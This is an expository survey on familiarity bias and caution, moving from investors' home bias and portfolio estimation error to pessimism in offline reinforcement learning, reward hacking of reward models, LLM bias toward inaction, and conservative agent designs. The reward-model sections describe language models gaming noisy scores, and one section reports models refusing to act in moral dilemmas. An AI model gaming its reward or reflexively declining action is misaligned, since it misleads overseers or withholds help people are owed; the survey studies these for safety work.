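The same objection applies more strongly to employers' shares, which made up about a third of the assets in large American retirement plans. In a survey, 803 workers considered their own employer's shares safer than a fund holding shares in many companies. Employees of Mercury Finance had about two-thirds of their plan in its shares at the end of 1994. In early 1997 the share price fell from $12.25 to $2.25 in just over three months.

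Benartzi, whose work Ivkovich and Weisbenner cite, found that the amount employees put into their company's shares didn't predict how those shares would do. This is evidence against the idea that familiarity means better information, because employees should then be better informed about their company than anyone.

Huberman also argues that better information should lead people to sell as often as to buy, because someone who understands the local telephone company will sometimes see that its shares are overpriced. Yet in every state, the local company had at least as many shareholder accounts as the average non-local one, and employees tended to hold their shares for years without trading on news.

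Huberman thinks people are too optimistic about what is familiar to them, and cites a study by Kilka and Weber of German and American business students. Both groups were less certain about the other country's shares, but they also expected higher returns at home. The more competent students felt to judge a share, the higher the return they expected from it. Shrinkage moves an uncertain estimate towards the average for shares of that kind, so it can't explain why Germans expected American shares to do worse than German ones while Americans expected the reverse.

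### Choosing what to learn about

In 2009, Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp proposed a model in which an information advantage could survive even when foreign news is easy to get. Investors in their model can do only a limited amount of research, and they decide what to study before they decide what to buy. An investor who starts out knowing slightly more about home assets may choose to study those, and so end up knowing much more about them.

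In a simplified example, home and foreign shares are both expected to return 5 percentage points more than a safe asset. For the investor, the standard deviation of the return is 15 points for home shares and 20 for foreign ones. The investor has time either to halve one of the variances or to split the time and divide both by $\sqrt2$.

If the investor had to hold equal amounts of each, it would be better to study the foreign shares, where there is more uncertainty to remove. But the investor can change the holdings after doing the research. Apart from a constant that depends on risk aversion, the expected benefit is then

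$$\sum_i\left[\left(1+\frac{\mu_i^2}{s_i^2}\right)k_i-1\right],$$

where $\mu_i$ is the expected extra return on asset $i$, $s_i$ is its standard deviation before any research, and $k_i$ is the factor by which research reduces its variance.

| Research | Expected benefit | Home share of the average holdings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 64% |
| Home only | 1.28 | 78% |
| Foreign only | 1.24 | 47% |
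| Divided equally | 1.07 | 64% |

Investors gain more by specialising in what they learn about than by dividing their effort, because information about an asset is more useful to someone who will own a lot of it, and investors own more of what they understand. Investors who specialise do better to learn about home assets. In the full model, prices strengthen the incentive to do so, because the most profitable facts are those that other investors have missed, and these are more likely to be about an investor's own country.

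The model is also a partial answer to Huberman's objection. An investor who researches a share is as likely to find bad news as good, but the research makes the share less risky to that investor, who will therefore hold more of it on average.

But the example's result depends on the assumption that halving the uncertainty takes equal effort for both assets. If the investor can instead buy a fixed number of equally accurate reports, each report removes more uncertainty about the foreign shares, so in the simplified version the investor should study those. The model also predicts that home holdings will earn more, so it can't justify the choices of investors whose familiar shares earn nothing extra. It fits the fund managers of the 1980s much better than the employees who held their company's shares for years without trading.

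### Estimation error in portfolios

Familiarity might still help investors who have no special information, by stopping them from acting on bad estimates. In the standard theory of portfolio choice, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, an investor who also has access to a safe asset should hold

$$w=\frac1\gamma\,\Sigma^{-1}\hat\mu.$$

Here $w$ lists the fraction of wealth to put in each risky asset, $\hat\mu$ lists the assets' estimated returns above the safe rate, $\Sigma$ describes how much the returns vary and move together, and $\gamma$ measures risk aversion. The formula treats the estimates as exact, so an investor who follows it puts too much money into whichever assets they have overestimated, which is another instance of the optimizer's curse.

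Garlappi, Uppal and Wang (2007), in *Portfolio Selection with Parameter and Model Uncertainty*, adapted the maxmin rule to this problem. Their investor draws a confidence interval around the estimated returns and chooses the portfolio that would do best if the true returns were the worst in that interval.

Suppose a home market and a foreign market both have a true expected return 5 percentage points above the safe rate. Each has a standard deviation of 20%, their correlation is 0.5, and the investor's risk aversion $\gamma$ is 3. The investor estimates the home return correctly but the foreign return 2 points too high or too low. The investor can correct for this by shrinking the foreign estimate halfway to 5, or by assuming the worst case, allowing for an error of 1 point at home and 4 points abroad.

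| Rule | Home / foreign if the foreign estimate is 7 | Home / foreign if the foreign estimate is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Take estimates at face value | 17% / 50% | 39% / 6% |
| Shrink | 22% / 39% | 33% / 17% |
| Use the worst case | 28% / 11% | 33% / 0% |
| True returns known | 28% / 28% | 28% / 28% |

The rest of the money goes into the safe asset. Shrinkage moves both portfolios towards the right one. The worst-case rule is an ambiguity penalty, so it produces home bias whether the foreign market looks good or bad, and it makes the mistake worse when the foreign estimate is too low.

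Unequal confidence causes the tilt. If the investor draws a single confidence region around all the returns together, consisting of every $\mu$ for which $(\hat\mu-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\hat\mu-\mu)\le\varepsilon$, the worst-case portfolio works out as

$$w=\left(1-\frac{\sqrt\varepsilon}{S}\right)\frac1\gamma\,\Sigma^{-1}\hat\mu,\qquad S=\sqrt{\hat\mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\hat\mu},$$

or nothing but the safe asset if $S$ is below $\sqrt\varepsilon$. This is the standard portfolio scaled down. When the foreign estimate is 7, $S$ is 0.36, so with $\sqrt\varepsilon=0.2$ the investor keeps 45% of each holding, which leaves 7% at home and 22% abroad. The investor owns fewer shares overall but has no new preference for home. As *Portfolio selection with parameter uncertainty*, an abstract on the same model, explains, ambiguity aversion can act in such cases as shrinkage of the whole portfolio towards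 the safe asset, or towards the portfolio with the lowest variance.

A Bayesian correction for estimation error can also lead away from home bias. Kellerer (2019) sets out a method that the economist Philippe Jorion published in 1986, for an investor who puts everything into risky assets. It mixes the standard portfolio with the minimum-variance one, giving the minimum-variance portfolio a weight of

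$$\phi=\frac{\nu}{n+\nu},\qquad \nu=\frac{N+2}{(\hat\mu-\mu_{\min})^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\hat\mu-\mu_{\min})},$$

where $n$ is the number of observations, $N$ is the number of assets and $\mu_{\min}$ is the estimated return of the minimum-variance portfolio. In the example with a foreign estimate of 7, the standard portfolio has 67% abroad. With 60 years of data, $\phi$ is 0.87 and the foreign share falls to 52%. An investor who distrusts the estimates therefore ends up close to an even split. Seasholes and Zhu's advice to households follows the same logic. They recommend index funds, which hold a whole market and require no opinion about individual companies.

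Garlappi and colleagues found that their worst-case portfolios were more stable over time than standard and Bayesian ones and earned more for the risk taken when tested on later data. This is good evidence for caution about estimated returns, but not for home bias, because a cautious portfolio can be diversified. *A shrinkage approach to model uncertainty and asset allocation* (Wang, 2005) shows that under the worst-case approach, investors who are averse to uncertainty about a standard pricing model may hold a portfolio that isn't efficient under any single forecast of returns. Ellsberg's bettors similarly made choices that fitted no single set of probabilities.

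### Ambiguity aversion in actual portfolios

John Maynard Keynes recommended putting money into a few companies one knows well, while Markowitz recommended spreading it widely. Boyle, Garlappi and colleagues (2010), in *Keynes Meets Markowitz*, derive both kinds of advice from one model of an ambiguity-averse investor. If the investor finds all assets equally ambiguous, the best portfolio is Markowitz's. If some are more familiar than others, the best portfolio puts more weight on the familiar ones. How much more depends on how unequal the ambiguity is and how imprecise the estimates are.

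The investor's foreign holding also depends on how much diversification helps. In the worst-case example with a foreign estimate of 7, the investor holds 11% abroad when the two markets have a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 0.75, the investor holds nothing abroad, because the foreign market offers less protection against a fall at home.

If ambiguity aversion explains home bias, people who show more ambiguity aversion in Ellsberg's problem should hold more of their portfolios in familiar assets. Dimmock, Kouwenberg, Mitchell and Peijnenburg measured ambiguity aversion in a survey of American households, using questions based on Ellsberg's urns. More ambiguity-averse people were less likely to own foreign shares and more likely to own shares in the company they worked for. In *Does Household Finance Matter?*, Bhamra and Uppal (2016) cite work by Dimmock and colleagues as evidence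 that households hold too few assets and favour familiar ones.

Correction for noise doesn't readily explain the link between urn choices and portfolios, because a bet on Ellsberg's unknown urn involves no inflated estimate. A general dislike of unknown odds would explain it better, though a survey can't rule out that something else, such as a poor grasp of finance, affects both. If the dislike is the cause, it can lead people to take more risk. A worker who avoids foreign shares because the odds are unclear, and buys the employer's shares because they feel safe, could lose both their job and their pension if the employer goes bankrupt.

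## Penalties on untested actions in machine learning

A hospital that wants software to recommend treatments can't let it experiment on patients, but can give it records of what doctors did and how their patients fared. In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act from a fixed set of records like these, without trying any actions itself. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, mention medicine and self-driving cars as fields where collecting new data can be costly and risky.

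The program can't try an overrated action and correct its estimate, so it is fully exposed to the optimizer's curse. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) give an extreme example in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*. Each of 1,000 actions earns either 1 point or nothing. One action earns the point 99% of the time, and the records contain 10,000 tries of it. The other 999 earn it 1% of the time, and the records contain one try of each. About ten of these bad actions will have succeeded by luck on their only try, so they have perfect averages. The good action has almost certainly failed at least once in 10,000 tries, so its average is lower. The program picks the action with the highest average, so it picks a bad one more than 99.99% of the time.

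### The pessimistic rule

Pessimism, in machine learning, means choosing actions by a cautious lower estimate of their value. In the simplest version, the program picks the action with the highest

$$\hat\mu_i-b_i,\qquad b_i=\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average payoff of action $i$ in the records, $n_i$ is the number of times it appears there, and $\beta$ sets the level of caution. With $\beta=2.3$, there is at least a 95% chance that all 1,000 true payoffs lie within $b_i$ of their averages. The good action then scores about 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97, and a bad action that got lucky scores 1 − 2.3 = −1.3.

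A short proof shows how much this rule can lose. Write $a$ for the action that is really best and $c$ for the one the program chooses. If all the true payoffs lie within their margins, then

$$\mu_a-\mu_c\;\le\;\mu_a-(\hat\mu_c-b_c)\;\le\;\mu_a-(\hat\mu_a-b_a)\;\le\;2b_a.$$

The first step holds because $c$ is worth at least its lower estimate, the second because $c$ has the highest lower estimate, and the third because the average for $a$ is at most $b_a$ too low. The loss therefore depends only on how well the records cover the best action. In the example it is at most 0.05 points, compared with 0.98 for the program that picks the highest average.

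Jin and colleagues prove the same kind of result for tasks with many steps, such as a course of treatment. Their program works backwards from the last step and subtracts a margin $\Gamma_h$ from the estimated value of each action at each step $h$. If the margins are large enough to cover the errors, its total loss is at most

$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}$ is an average over the situations $s_h$ and actions $a_h$ that would arise if someone followed the best possible plan, $\pi^*$. Gaps in the records elsewhere don't matter. Jin and colleagues point out that the margin is an exploration bonus with its sign flipped.

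The penalty has to differ between actions because, as Buckman and colleagues note, subtracting the same large amount from every estimate is pessimistic but leaves the choice unchanged. Margins that depend only on the number of tries can be larger than necessary. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) recommends margins that also reflect how much the payoffs vary. In the example, the good action's payoff hardly varies, so if the program had this information, the action's margin could fall from 0.023 to about 0.005.

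Buckman and colleagues tested these ideas on a small grid world and four simplified Atari games. Programs that took averages at face value did well with records from a random player but badly with records from a near-perfect one, because a skilled player leaves most actions untried and many of the estimates can be badly wrong. In most of the games, a program with a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour copied good players and improved somewhat on poor ones. In Freeway, it did barely better than copying, even where the face-value program played almost perfectly.

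That failure illustrates the general drawback of pessimism. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this drawback as avoiding actions that the data cover poorly, even when their true value might be high.

### Why pessimism isn't always best

Suppose we reverse Buckman and colleagues' example, so that the records contain 10,000 tries of each bad action and only one of the good action. The table gives the average payoff of four rules in both versions. The optimistic rule adds the margin instead of subtracting it, and the shrinkage rule starts from the assumption that an action's probability of paying is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

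| Rule | Good action well tested | Bad actions well tested |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Pessimistic | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Optimistic | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Shrinkage | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Shrinkage works in both cases because it moves the estimate after a single success down to 2/3 and the estimate after a single failure up to 1/3. These estimates depend on the prior, though. If a program had learned from the other 999 actions that nearly every action succeeds 1% of the time, its estimate after one success would be lower than 2/3.

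Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proved that the first three rules all have nearly the best possible worst-case performance in the basic setting of one choice among several actions with fixed records. The worst case depends on the least-tested action. If that action might be the best one, no rule can reliably tell whether it is, and adding or subtracting a margin doesn't supply the missing information. Jin and colleagues had shown that pessimism is close to optimal in the worst case for one class of many-step tasks, but in the basic setting at least, being close to optimal in the worst case is no reason to prefer pessimism to the alternatives.

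Xiao and colleagues also proved that no rule does nearly as well as possible on every individual problem. Any rule that does well on one problem will do arbitrarily worse than another reasonable rule on some other problem.

Pessimism does better than the other two rules under a different criterion, which divides a rule's loss by how hard it is to predict the best action's value, even knowing which action is best. Under this criterion, pessimism is close to optimal, and the other two rules can be arbitrarily worse. But the criterion gives less weight to losses on problems where the best action is poorly tested, which is where pessimism does badly, so someone who cares equally about all problems needs another reason to choose it.

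One such reason is that pessimism does better on most problems when there are many actions. Suppose there are ten actions and the records cover five of them well, chosen at random. Xiao and colleagues' results imply that pessimism has a better guarantee than optimism unless those five are the five worst, which has a probability of 1 in 252. When there are two actions and only one is well tested, each rule does better half the time. Their simulations showed the same pattern in actual losses. This fits the earlier calculations, in which a fixed penalty did not help when there was one unfamiliar option from the same prior but did when there were ten.

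Buckman and colleagues argue that real tasks usually resemble their example more than its reverse, because there are far more bad ways of acting than good ones and the records cover only a few of the possible actions. If skilled people produced the records, the familiar actions are also better than average. The case for a penalty therefore again depends on a prior, in this case that untested actions tend to be worse than familiar ones.

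### Reward models and distance penalties

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they use a reward model, a second model trained on human judgements to score answers. The score is a noisy estimate of how good an answer is. If developers train a language model to get high scores, or have it write many answers and keep the one with the highest score, they tend to get answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking.

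A common precaution is to penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. During training it then maximises

$$\text{average score}-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's answers $\pi$ have moved from the original model's answers $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The original model is a familiar default, and the penalty acts as a status quo preference.

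In an early test of this penalty, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared the score used in training with the score from a better "gold" reward model, which stood in for true quality. At a given distance from the original model, the penalty raised the training score but did not measurably improve the gold score.

A large enough error in the score can overwhelm the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its score, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the original model gives a strange answer once in 1,000 tries, and the reward model wrongly scores it $7\beta$ higher than the usual answer. Since $e^7$ is about 1,100, the trained model will give the strange answer 52% of the time.

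Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, instead use a chi-squared penalty, based on the square of the relative change in each answer's probability. An answer's probability then rises in proportion to its score rather than exponentially. With the same $\beta$ and error, the strange answer would appear 0.8% of the time.

### Panels of reward models

Distance penalties don't account for how reliable a particular score is. Counting past tries, as in the example with 1,000 actions, doesn't help either, because almost every long answer is new. One alternative is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared three ways of combining their scores: taking the average; taking the lowest score, which is close to the maxmin rule; and subtracting a multiple of the variance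 from the average, which is an ambiguity penalty.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three can be derived from one formula,

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

where the average is over the possible scores. A very large $\beta$ gives the average score and a very small one gives the lowest. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the result is $\mu-\sigma^2/2\beta$.

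The formula also gives the sure amount that Compte and Postlewaite's risk-averse agent would accept in place of an uncertain score, if its risk aversion $\lambda$ were $1/\beta$. Risk aversion therefore justifies the formula's penalty, which would still apply if the average score had already been corrected for the optimizer's curse. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version, in which uncertainty raises the score, by starting from Bayesian inference instead of an imagined opponent who worsens the scores.

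The variance version can go wrong when scores aren't normally distributed. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 2 points and the other two give it −2. The average is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56, so with $\beta=0.25$ the penalised score is −3.9, far below the lowest individual score. The full formula gives −1.6. The variance is also hard to estimate from a small panel. With five models, the typical error is about 71% of the variance.

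### Choosing among hundreds of answers

The curse is easiest to see in best-of-N selection, where a language model writes $N$ answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Huang and colleagues proved that, ignoring constants and logarithms, the expected loss compared with a good alternative is at most about

$$\frac{C}{N}+\sqrt N\,\varepsilon,$$

for true rewards between 0 and 1. Here $\varepsilon$ is the typical error of the reward model on ordinary answers, and $C$ is large if the language model rarely writes answers as good as the alternative's. A larger $N$ makes a good answer more likely to be available, but also gives the reward model more chances to overrate a bad one. If $C$ is 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the expression is smallest at about 160 answers. By 10,000 answers it has reached 1, so it guarantees nothing.

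Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the loss does grow this way. Their own method selects answers using the chi-squared penalty and guarantees a loss of at most about $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$, however many answers the language model writes. This guarantee requires developers to set the penalty according to $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which they may not know. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that true quality inevitably rises and then falls under a broad class of selection methods, and proposes tuning how heavily the selection relies on the score.

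Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a penalty on individual answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity when it processes typical answers to school maths problems. The network's predictions are worse for unusual answers, so its error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. Yu and colleagues subtracted this error from the reward score, whereas other researchers have used a similar error as an exploration bonus.

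The experiments used the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, a small open language model, and up to 512 answers per question. In the table, the number before the slash is the percentage of questions answered correctly at the best number of answers, and the number after it is the percentage with all 512.

| Test | Reward score only | Score minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3 / 71.5 | 82.6 / 81.1 | 81.3 / 80.3 |
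| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5 / 8.5 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 13.6 / 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (other reasoning) | 17.3 / 1.7 | 18.5 / 11.0 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

With 512 answers, the penalty helped on all three tests. On the two harder ones, the best method was to ignore the reward score and keep the most familiar-looking answer. This is an extreme case of the earlier result that an agent may do better by considering only familiar options. On BigBench-Hard, choosing by the reward score alone did so badly that almost any other method would have done better.

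Part of the gain may come from favoring answers that follow instructions, rather than from correcting for noise. Yu and colleagues describe an incorrect, long-winded answer that ignored the required format. The reward model ranked it first of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. Because typical answers follow the format, a penalty on unfamiliar answers also tends to lower the rank of those that don't. A simple format check might have achieved some of the same improvement.

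The results also depend on how familiarity is measured. When Yu and colleagues used a larger network that predicted the reward model's activity more accurately, selection became slightly worse, because the network also predicted well on unusual answers and no longer flagged them. Using a random network's activity in place of the reward model's was worse still. With 512 answers, the best result on GSM8K for this version was 74.9%, against 81.0% for the original method.

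### When every judge makes the same mistake

An uncertainty penalty fails if the model is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar input. If every reward model in a panel overrates long answers by 3 points, the average is 3 points too high, but their scores agree, so the penalty is zero. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found shared errors of this kind. Panels reduced reward hacking without eliminating it, and they worked better when their members differed in their initial training as well as in the later fine-tuning.

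Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement can't reveal a shared error. Suppose judge $j$ gives an answer the score $q+c+u_j$, where $q$ is its true quality, $c$ is an error common to all the judges and $u_j$ is that judge's own error. Comparing the judges' scores reveals something about the $u_j$, but an answer with high quality and no shared error gets the same scores as a worse answer with a large one. For $J$ judges with independent errors of their own, the variance of the average's error is

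$$\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},$$

so adding judges reduces only the second part. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. This implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between their errors, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8.

They also compared ways of combining five judges' scores to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. Averaging the scores found a correct answer to 12 problems, and taking the lowest score or subtracting an uncertainty penalty found 13. The best single judge found nine, and a perfect judge could have found 44. The differences between the ways of combining scores could easily be due to chance, particularly since the model that wrote the answers was tiny and only 3% of its answers were correct. But the result gives no sign that pessimism adds much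 to averaging when the judges share most of their errors.

Some methods don't rely on disagreement between models. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers that are far from familiar ones in the reward model's internal representation. This can catch an unusual answer even if a panel of models would have agreed on its score. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) lists other methods, including asking a language model how confident it is. But distance is only a rough guide to error, so a correct but original answer may receive the same penalty as a misleading one. Buckman and colleagues point out that a penalty on departures from recorded behaviour treats them all as equally uncertain, and that it persists even when the records are extensive enough to show which action is best.

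Hahami and colleagues suggest improving the uncertainty estimates themselves. Reward models usually learn only which of two answers people preferred, so a 51% preference and a 99% preference are treated the same in training. Training on the percentages should make a model's confidence more accurate, but it wouldn't remove a bias that the people or their judgements share.

Developers need evidence from outside the panel to detect a shared error. A stronger judge helps only if its own errors are small, because those errors look like errors shared by the panel. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures of quality with unrelated errors can solve this problem. They tried the method on maths problems, where a program can check the final answer, but their 80 pairs of answers were too few to give a useful limit on the error, which they estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

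## Whether AI agents should prefer familiar actions

Language models increasingly work as agents, taking actions such as running code, sending messages and spending money. People and animals got their caution from evolution and experience, but developers can partly choose how cautious an AI agent will be.

### How cautious language models are

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, gave language models a version of Ellsberg's two-urn problem. One urn held 25 red balls and 25 black ones, and the other held 50 balls in an unspecified mix. The model had to choose an urn, and a red ball won a prize, such as $30. The researchers varied the prize and the order of the options. Most of the models, which came from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, chose the urn with the known mix nearly every time, far more consistently than people do. One version of Olmo 3 chose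 mostly according to the order of the options, which made it look neutral.

This result shows which option the models prefer, but not how strongly. They couldn't answer that they were indifferent, so a model with a slight preference for known odds could choose them every time. The prize also always depended on drawing red, so a model that expected the unknown urn to hold few red balls would choose the known urn even if it weren't averse to ambiguity. The monkeys and apes might have done the same.

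The same models show no general attachment to what they have. When asked to price small items such as a mug, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 would pay $7.89 on average but would sell the items for $5.17. People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay for it. To check whether the model took selling to mean getting rid of something unwanted, Tak and colleagues told it that the item was a gift and that somebody had offered to buy it. Its selling price still stayed well below its buying price.

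*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that models favour inaction. It uses 218 moral dilemmas, each written in two versions. In one version of one dilemma, a friend will put an injured deer out of its misery only if you ask. In the other, the friend will do it unless you object. A model that answers "no" to both has chosen inaction each time, even though the deer dies in only one version. Eight models did this in 6% to 55% of the dilemmas, averaging 30%. In a further set of models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did it in 18% and Grok 4.3 in 12%. Lee and colleagues had selected dilemmas likely to reveal the bias, and the average for the eight models fell to 17% on a random sample from the full pool.

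Some of the models' apparent preference for inaction may be a preference for the word "no". *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, reports that models endorsed inaction more often than people did, but also that all except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" whatever the question. In Lee and colleagues' dilemmas, "no" always meant inaction, so their test can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for answering "no".

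Lee and colleagues also tried something close to a reversal test, in which models gave a tentative answer, imagined the same situation with the opposite default, and then answered again. This raised the average rate of double inaction from 30% to 57%. Lee and colleagues suspect the models committed themselves to inaction in the tentative answer and then defended it. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering lowered the rate to 14%, although the share of dilemmas in which they intervened both times rose from 6% to 14%.

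*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the choices of language models in two slot-machine games with those of people who played the same games in earlier studies. With two machines whose average payoffs stayed fixed, models that reasoned before choosing sought out information about as much as people did. With four machines whose payoffs drifted over 300 rounds, these models explored less effectively than people. A familiar machine can become a bad one in the second game, so an agent that stops checking the others may keep choosing it when another pays more.

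The models in these studies are smaller or older than the strongest agents now in use. Models' caution could also have changed as they improved, and not always in the direction economists call rational. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2023 and 2024 and found that larger and newer ones made fewer mistakes about probability but gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences. Claude 2 showed the usual human bias on one of six preference questions, and Claude 3 Opus showed it on four.

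### What developers ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document on how their models should behave. In its constitution for the Claude models, Anthropic forbids some actions outright and asks Claude to weigh the costs and benefits of most others. One factor is how severe a possible harm would be, including "how reversible or irreversible it is". Anthropic also asks Claude to keep a strong default towards conventional, expected behaviour, even when its own reasoning leads to an unusual conclusion.

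Anthropic doesn't want Claude to be this cautious about everything. It tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as "an automatically safe choice", and *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists asking clarifying questions "more than necessary for simple agentic tasks" as a fault.

In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) distinguishes an assistant that pursues the wrong goal, perhaps because it misread the user or obeyed instructions hidden in a website, from one that makes mistakes while pursuing the right goal. Clarifying questions help the assistant avoid pursuing the wrong goal, while limits on side effects reduce the damage from mistakes. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents to "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

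Apart from the default towards conventional behaviour, this guidance is about avoiding harm, and unfamiliarity matters only as a warning sign of it. An agent could follow nearly all of the guidance and still try a method nobody has used before, as long as it could undo the results.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Researchers have also proposed designs that build caution into how an agent chooses. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that keeps many possible models of the world and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. Before acting, it lists the models from most to least probable and stops once their total probability passes a threshold $\beta$. It then looks for the plan with the best worst case among the listed models,

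$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in M_\beta} V_\nu^{\pi},$$

where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected reward of plan $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is true. This is the maxmin rule, with a set of models that shrinks as the agent learns.

Suppose an ordinary action is worth 6 points, and there are two models of an action that nobody has ever taken. Under the first model, which has a probability of 99%, the new action is worth 10 points. Under the second, which has a probability of 1%, it is worth nothing. An agent that maximises expected reward values the new action at 9.9 points and takes it. If $\beta$ is 99.5%, the pessimistic agent has to list both models, so it values the new action at zero and takes the ordinary one. If $\beta$ is 95%, it lists only the first model and takes the new action.

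Ordinary experience can't remove the bad model, because the two models disagree only about what follows the new action. Until someone takes that action, nothing the agent sees changes the odds between them. Cohen and Hutter use this to prove that, with $\beta$ high enough, the agent will very probably never cause an event of a kind that has not happened before. Its designers don't have to list the events they are worried about.

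An agent like this would rarely explore, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who could be a person. At each step the agent draws an estimate of what the mentor would achieve. If the estimate is sufficiently above the agent's own worst-case value, the mentor acts instead and the agent watches. If the mentor takes the new action and it goes well, the agent can drop the bad model and take the action itself later. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance will eventually roughly match or exceed the mentor's, and that the chance of needing the mentor falls towards zero.

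These are strong guarantees, but they require the true model of the world to be among those the agent considers, and nobody could do the full calculation in practice. The proof also doesn't provide a value of $\beta$ that developers could know is high enough. The agent avoids unprecedented good events as carefully as bad ones, and if a mentor causes a disaster once, that kind of disaster is no longer unprecedented.

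### Sampling from human-like actions

Jessica Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, proposed a simpler way to limit an agent's search. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions that a person might take in its situation. It ranks them by estimated value, keeps the best fraction $q$, and picks one of those at random, with probability proportional to how likely a person would be to take it.

No action can then become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was for a person. For any harm $c$, however the agent's estimates are wrong,

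$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{person}}[c].$$

An agent that picks the top-ranked action has no such limit. Suppose the values of human-like actions average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 15. Suppose also that one action in 10,000 is a disaster worth −1,000 that the estimates wrongly rank above everything else. The agent will then choose a disaster whenever one is among its options.

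| Rule | Average value if no disaster | Chance of disaster | Average value overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate a person | 50 | 0.01% | 50 |
| Sample from the best 10% | 60 | 0.1% | 59 |
| Sample from the best 1% | 65 | 1% | 54 |
| Sample from the best 0.1% | 69 | 10% | −38 |
| Take the top-ranked action | – | 100% | −1,000 |

Quantilizing helps only when the highest estimates include errors much worse than ordinary noise. Without such errors, a stricter selection would always be better, because a higher estimate would still mean a higher expected value. To choose $q$ well, a developer has to know roughly how often human-like actions are disastrous and how bad the disasters are.

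The risk also builds up with repeated choices. If each action a quantilizer samples from the best 10% has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, then sampling a thousand times gives a 63% chance of at least one. The agent could instead apply the rule once to a whole plan, but then it would need a good model of entire human plans. A quantilizer also can never do much that people wouldn't, which rules out much of what people want from advanced AI.

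### Penalties on side effects

A third approach lets the agent search freely but charges it for changing things that its task doesn't mention. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli give the agent a set of other goals and measure how each action would affect its ability to achieve them. Leaving out a scaling factor, the agent maximises

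$$R(s,a)-\lambda\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

$R(s,a)$ is the reward for the task, $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could do on goal $i$ after action $a$, and $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ is how well it could do after doing nothing for one step.

Suppose a robot gets 10 points for delivering a parcel by a short route that breaks a vase, and 8 points for taking a longer route that avoids it. Breaking the vase changes the robot's ability to achieve other goals by 5 points, and any delivery changes it by 1. If the robot loses $\lambda$ points for each point of change, the short route is worth $10-6\lambda$ and the long one $8-\lambda$. The robot breaks the vase if $\lambda$ is below 0.4 and stays where it is if $\lambda$ is above 8. For values in between, the penalty works and the robot takes the long route. Those values are easy to find here because we know what the vase is worth.

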